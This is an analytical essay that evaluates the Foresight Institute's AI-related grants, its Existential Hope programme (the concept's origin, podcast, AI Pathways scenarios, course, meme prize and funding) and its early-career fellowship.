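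More recently, Foresight has claimed only that neurotechnology could improve humanity's "defensive position" as AI advances. Brain-computer interfaces or better models of the brain might help with that even if nobody ever completes an emulation. This claim is easier to believe, but it is too vague to give a funder much basis for choosing between projects.

Neurotechnology could also speed up AI. In 2025 Foresight invited work on "biologically inspired architectures", and a design that makes an AI system more robust might well make it more capable too. Foresight responds by looking for differential technology development, which means advancing safer technologies faster than dangerous ones. The open-source rule makes this harder, because companies building ordinary AI can use whatever the grantees publish. Foresight defends openness by arguing that concentrating computing power, talent and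 decisions in a few hands is itself dangerous.

The same worry applies at least as strongly to automated research. Foresight wants tools that review literature, generate hypotheses and design experiments, and these would be as useful for making AI more powerful as for making it safer.

Computer security has the strongest case of the original areas. Better protection for AI systems is useful whether advanced AI arrives in two years or twenty, and it doesn't depend on emulating a brain first. But security is less neglected than brain emulation. SFF's 2026 round recommended $439,000 for Security Level 5, whose task force includes the Foresight grantee Lisa Thiergart, and $598,000 for TamperSec, which works on secure hardware for AI. A small funder like Foresight can still find good security projects that others have missed.

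## Existential Hope and the fellowship

Foresight's Existential Hope programme and its fellowship try to change what people imagine and whom they know. This leaves outsiders much less evidence of results to look for than Foresight's AI safety grants, which pay for named projects.

### Where the idea comes from

Cotton-Barratt and Ord, two researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, introduced the term "existential hope" in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015) while trying to define existential risk. They begin with the simplest definition of an existential catastrophe, extinction. They then imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the world, allows no escape and lasts for thousands of years, until a volcanic eruption kills everyone. Under the simple definition, the eruption is the catastrophe, although most of the harm came when the regime took hold.

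The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition fits this case better because it also includes the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. It is harder to apply if the regime leaves a slight chance of escape. The takeover still seems like something people should do almost anything to prevent, but if humanity does escape, the loss was never permanent.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each weighted by its probability. The opposite is an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that leaves the future with much more expected value than before. Existential hope is the chance of such an event. They took "eucatastrophe" from J. R. R. Tolkien, who coined it for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale.

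To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a flourishing future is worth 100, every other future is worth nothing, and humanity has a 60% chance of flourishing. The expected value is 60. A regime then takes over, leaving a 5% chance of escape, after which the chance of flourishing would return to 60%. The expected value drops to 3, so the takeover is an existential catastrophe. If the regime later makes escape impossible, the value drops from 3 to 0, which is a second existential catastrophe because all the remaining value is lost. If people escape instead, the value rises from 3 to 60. The escape is a eucatastrophe, even though it only restores the original odds.

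Cotton-Barratt and Ord think the origin of life was probably a real eucatastrophe. They concede that the concept is not strictly necessary, because Bostrom's definition compares the world with the best it could become, so a missed eucatastrophe already counts as a catastrophe. They defend the new word on the grounds that people think more easily about events than about non-events. If life never starts on a planet where it could have, it is more natural to call that a missed chance than a catastrophe lasting billions of years. Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, also treats the idea as a natural inverse of catastrophe, but she considers separately how useful it is likely to be in practice.

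Cotton-Barratt and Ord define existential hope in terms of objective probabilities, so it increases only when a much better future becomes more likely, not when people merely become more optimistic. Foresight uses the term more loosely. Existential Hope's *What if the future could actually be good?* defines it as a belief that people can build a future in which humanity flourishes, and adds that this depends on ambitious and deliberate action.

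The programme's argument therefore needs an extra step, because a podcast that makes listeners more hopeful increases existential hope in the original sense only if it also leads someone to do something that improves the odds. The 2015 paper's example of people already pursuing existential hope was those trying to make the world robust to whatever obstacles come, which sounds more like Foresight's work on computer security than its work on storytelling.

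### What the programme makes

Allison Duettmann founded the website Existentialhope.com, according to Foresight Institute's *2023 Existential Hope Day Report* (2023). Beatrice Erkers co-founded the Existential Hope programme and directs it. The two host a podcast in which scientists and other thinkers describe a future they would like to see. Guests have included the physicist David Deutsch, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister.

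Existential Hope's newsletter has over 17,000 subscribers. The five podcast episodes it posted there between April and mid-June 2026 got only two to six likes each, while an essay called "Beyond optimization" got 38. Likes are a poor measure of a podcast's audience because most people listen elsewhere, but these counts give little sign of a large and enthusiastic following.

The most substantial recent output is AI Pathways, a pair of scenarios that Erkers wrote with Linda Petrini and published in August 2025. Erkers and Petrini thought that discussion of AI's future focused too much on artificial general intelligence (AGI), short timelines and centralised control. They interviewed experts and put the drafts through several rounds of feedback.

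One scenario is about "Tool AI", powerful systems that people can control and that have little ability to act on their own. It explores how far such tools could provide the expected benefits of AGI without the same risks. The other is about "d/acc", short for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration. In that future, many separate groups develop technology, with an emphasis on protection and resilience. The scenario includes local energy storage, community food production and scientists with several sources of income.

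The Foresight Institute credits 26 people for interviews or feedback, 13 for each scenario. They include the economist Anton Korinek, Owen Cotton-Barratt, and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Foresight also worked with Metaculus to publish forecasting questions about milestones in each scenario, and offered $5,000 to the eight people who wrote the best comments on them.

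The launch post on the Effective Altruism Forum drew four comments, two of them from people connected with the project. One of the other two responded to a claim in the Tool AI scenario that nearly every expert interviewed preferred that kind of future, at least for the near term. The commenter had run a survey on the same forum in which only one of 39 people voted to ban AI agents, though that option implied a permanent ban. The reply was that most of the experts saw Tool AI as a temporary stage that would keep the option of AGI open until society was better prepared.

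This makes the experts' preference less surprising, but their preference is still weak evidence of what experts in general think, because Foresight chose the interviewees and many already had ties to it. Duettmann, for example, is its chief executive, and Christine Peterson is its co-founder.

The comment on the d/acc scenario was more damaging to its realism. It pointed out that batteries are far too expensive to store several days of power, that growing food in containers under artificial light is very inefficient, and that most scientists would rather specialise than juggle several careers. It also agreed with some of the scenario, including the idea that local energy projects could pay for themselves by selling services to the grid. The exchange is a modest success for the project, whose stated aim was to make these futures concrete enough to criticise.

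Foresight also made a free online course, "Worldbuilding Hopeful Futures with AI". Worldbuilding means imagining a future in detail and then asking what would have to happen to reach it. Guest lecturers include Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who discusses the leading AI companies, and the historian and novelist Ada Palmer, who discusses long-range thinking. Learners can submit their own vision of 2035. The course is meant for newcomers, especially people without a technical background. Erkers acknowledged in *elteerkers's quick takes* that it would probably contain few new concepts for readers who already worried about AI risk.

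That is a sensible division of labour, since specialists already have plenty to read. The course's success then depends on how many newcomers finish it and what they do next. One learner, responding publicly to Beatrice's *We made a course about AI, the future & hope*, found the course simple and well structured after the first part, but that is little evidence of how many will finish or what they will do afterwards.

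A smaller project, a $10,000 prize for the best meme conveying a hopeful future, caused more argument. *Launching the $10,000 Existential Hope Meme Prize* (elte, 2025) announced it in September 2025. The reasoning was that short phrases and stories shape how people think, and that the familiar ones, such as *1984* and "P(doom)" (a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe), are mostly bleak.

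Several commenters on *Launching the $10,000 Existential Hope Meme Prize* thought the prize was a waste of money. One suggested spending $100 and using the rest to save children or animals, and others feared bad publicity. Defenders replied that a $100 prize, discounted by the odds of winning, would not motivate serious work, and that a cultural reference as strong as *1984* would be worth a year of somebody's time. A sceptic doubted that any competition had more than a 5% chance of producing one. But at 5%, the prize would cost an average of $200,000 per success, which would be very cheap. The sceptic's objection holds only if the true chance is far lower, which it may well be.

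The programme continued in 2026 with another $10,000 competition, the AI Futures Challenge, which was open to students and beginners until the end of June. In *Hyper-Entities*, Petrini and Erkers chose 39 imagined technologies and systems from more than 300 candidates in the programme's own podcast transcripts, essays and competition entries. A "hyper-entity" is something that does not exist yet but already affects investment and coordination because people expect it. Because the candidates came from Foresight's guests and contributors, the collection is a good guide to their hopes but not to what other people expect.

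### Can hopeful stories steer technology?

Foresight's basic argument in its *Existential Hope Workshops Reports* is that "we cannot create what we cannot imagine". People who can picture only disasters may know what to avoid but have no shared goal to work towards. A detailed vision could help them notice which technologies and institutions are missing.

The Future of Life Institute is the programme's main known funder. Its *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology* cites the optimistic science fiction of the 1960s, especially *Star Trek*, as proof that stories can inspire real inventions and change attitudes to technology.

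Some engineers plausibly took ideas from *Star Trek*, but it is much harder to show that their inventions would have come later, or not at all, without it. People also forget the many fictional devices that nobody built. Both organisations want stories about AI to help steer a whole technology away from a dangerous path, which would be a bigger achievement than inspiring an engineer to build a gadget.

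According to the same page, technology's promise to solve the world's most pressing problems has not yet become real-world impact, so the world needs more positive stories. The gap between promise and impact could just as easily mean that stories have little effect compared with money, competition and regulation.

A more testable version of the argument appeared on Foresight's podcast in June 2026, in an episode with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis titled "AI acts like a sci-fi villain because we trained it that way". Language models learn from human writing, so gloomy fiction might influence how they behave. Researchers could test this by changing the stories in a model's training data and measuring how its behavior changes. Even a positive result would be little evidence that Foresight's own scenarios affect models, because they are a tiny part of the text available to train on.

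The Metaculus questions do not solve the measurement problem either, because they can show whether forecasters expect a milestone in one of the scenarios, but not whether publishing the scenario made it more likely. Following people over time would give better evidence, for instance by asking learners about their plans before the course and a year after it. Foresight could also track the projects that win its competitions. In February 2024 the Flourishing Foundation, which wants consumer AI products to promote human well-being, won a hackathon on designing institutions for advanced AI. If the foundation went on to change how companies build those products, that would be a much stronger argument for the programme than the example of *Star Trek*.

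### Money earmarked for Existential Hope

The Future of Life Institute has published three grants to Foresight related to this work. Two date from 2023, for $1 million and $290,000. The $290,000 grant covered both Existential Hope and the Tech Trees, which are maps of the technical steps towards a goal such as secure AI, but the Future of Life Institute does not say how the money was divided. The most recent grant, published on 17 July 2026, is $485,000 to expand Existential Hope and involve more people from around the world.

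The last figure happens to match SFF's 2021 recommendation for the AI Objectives Institute, but the two have nothing to do with each other.

The three grants came from the Future of Life Institute, not SFF, although the two organisations are close. Tallinn co-founded the institute, and the institute was a Funder in both of SFF's 2023 rounds. The three grants total $1.775 million. SFF's recorded general support for Foresight totals about $1.13 million, including the 2026 recommendations but excluding matching money.

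The Future of Life Institute is a donor, but it also lists AI Pathways, the worldbuilding course and the 2024 hackathon among its own projects. Two of its staff, Anthony Aguirre and Emilia Javorsky, contributed to AI Pathways, and it interviewed Erkers about the scenarios on its podcast. Its enthusiasm is therefore not independent. The 2026 grant probably came too late to have paid for any of these projects, so the 2023 money is a likelier source.

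### The fellowship

The Foresight Fellowship lasts a year and is for early-career scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs in Foresight's fields, including secure AI and Existential Hope. Foresight Institute's *Foresight Fellowship* lists what fellows receive:

- introductions to senior scientists, funders and mentors
- paid travel to one technical workshop and one Vision Weekend, Foresight's annual conference
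- membership of a seminar group, where they can present their work
- quarterly career calls
- priority access to the AI Nodes

The list does not include a stipend, and the fellowship is closer to membership in a well-connected professional group than to a research job. There is no minimum amount of work, and Foresight Institute's *Apply to Foresight's 2023 Fellowship Program* told applicants that they would continue in their existing careers.

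Foresight looks for fellows with a strong record, technically feasible work and large ambitions. It chose the 2024 fellows after weeks of reviews and interviews, from three times as many applications as the year before. Foresight Institute's third-quarter *2023 Progress Update and Future Plans* (2023) reported more than 75 fellows, but the institute supported only 43 in 2024. It now takes seven fellows a year each in secure AI and Existential Hope. If it takes the same number in its other four fields, the total is 42, so the fellowship has probably stayed near its 2024 size.

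Jamie Joyce, a fellow working on AI safety, runs the Society Library, which maps public debates. Foresight Institute's second-quarter *2023 Progress Update and Future Plans* (2023) announced that she was starting to map the arguments about AI alignment and existential risk, and that the project had an offer of $150,000 in matching funds. That summer she held weekly hackathons for it at the Internet Archive in San Francisco.

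David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, published a paper with Christoph Winter and Nicholas Hollman in *American Philosophical Quarterly* during the 2023 fellowship year. It dealt with how to align the values of advanced AI systems that act as judges. Academic papers often take more than a year to go from first draft to publication, so he may well have started it before he became a fellow.

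Nora Ammann, whose talk on resilience Foresight lists among those by its fellows and alumni, has had the most striking career since. According to MATS's *Nora Ammann*, she is now a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. She runs Safeguarded AI, a programme of about £60 million to build mathematical tools that let AI agents produce software and hardware proven to meet its specification. But according to Foresight Institute's *Nora Ammann*, she was already the co-founder and head of the research organisation now called Principles of Intelligence, so she would have been a strong candidate for a senior post without Foresight's help.

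The same difficulty arises with Fin Moorhouse, an Existential Hope fellow. He and the philosopher Will MacAskill wrote *Better Futures*, a series on how to think about very good long-term outcomes, a subject that closely matches the programme's aims. In its announcement of the meme prize, Foresight praised the series but did not mention any role for the fellowship in producing it.

Foresight selects people who are already doing well, so their later success would look impressive even if the fellowship had no effect. The most useful comparison would be with applicants it narrowly turned down, and there must have been plenty after the surge in applications for 2024. Without that comparison, the best evidence would be a fellow who could name a co-founder, donor or idea that came from a Foresight introduction. The 2023 reports mostly list achievements under the heading "success stories", including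 the launch of a website for Ross Gruetzemacher's Transformative Futures Institute.

The fellowship's low cost is an argument for it. If travel and accommodation for the two events cost $3,000 a person, which is only a guess, 43 fellows would cost $129,000 a year before staff time. One introduction that led to an important project could justify that expense.
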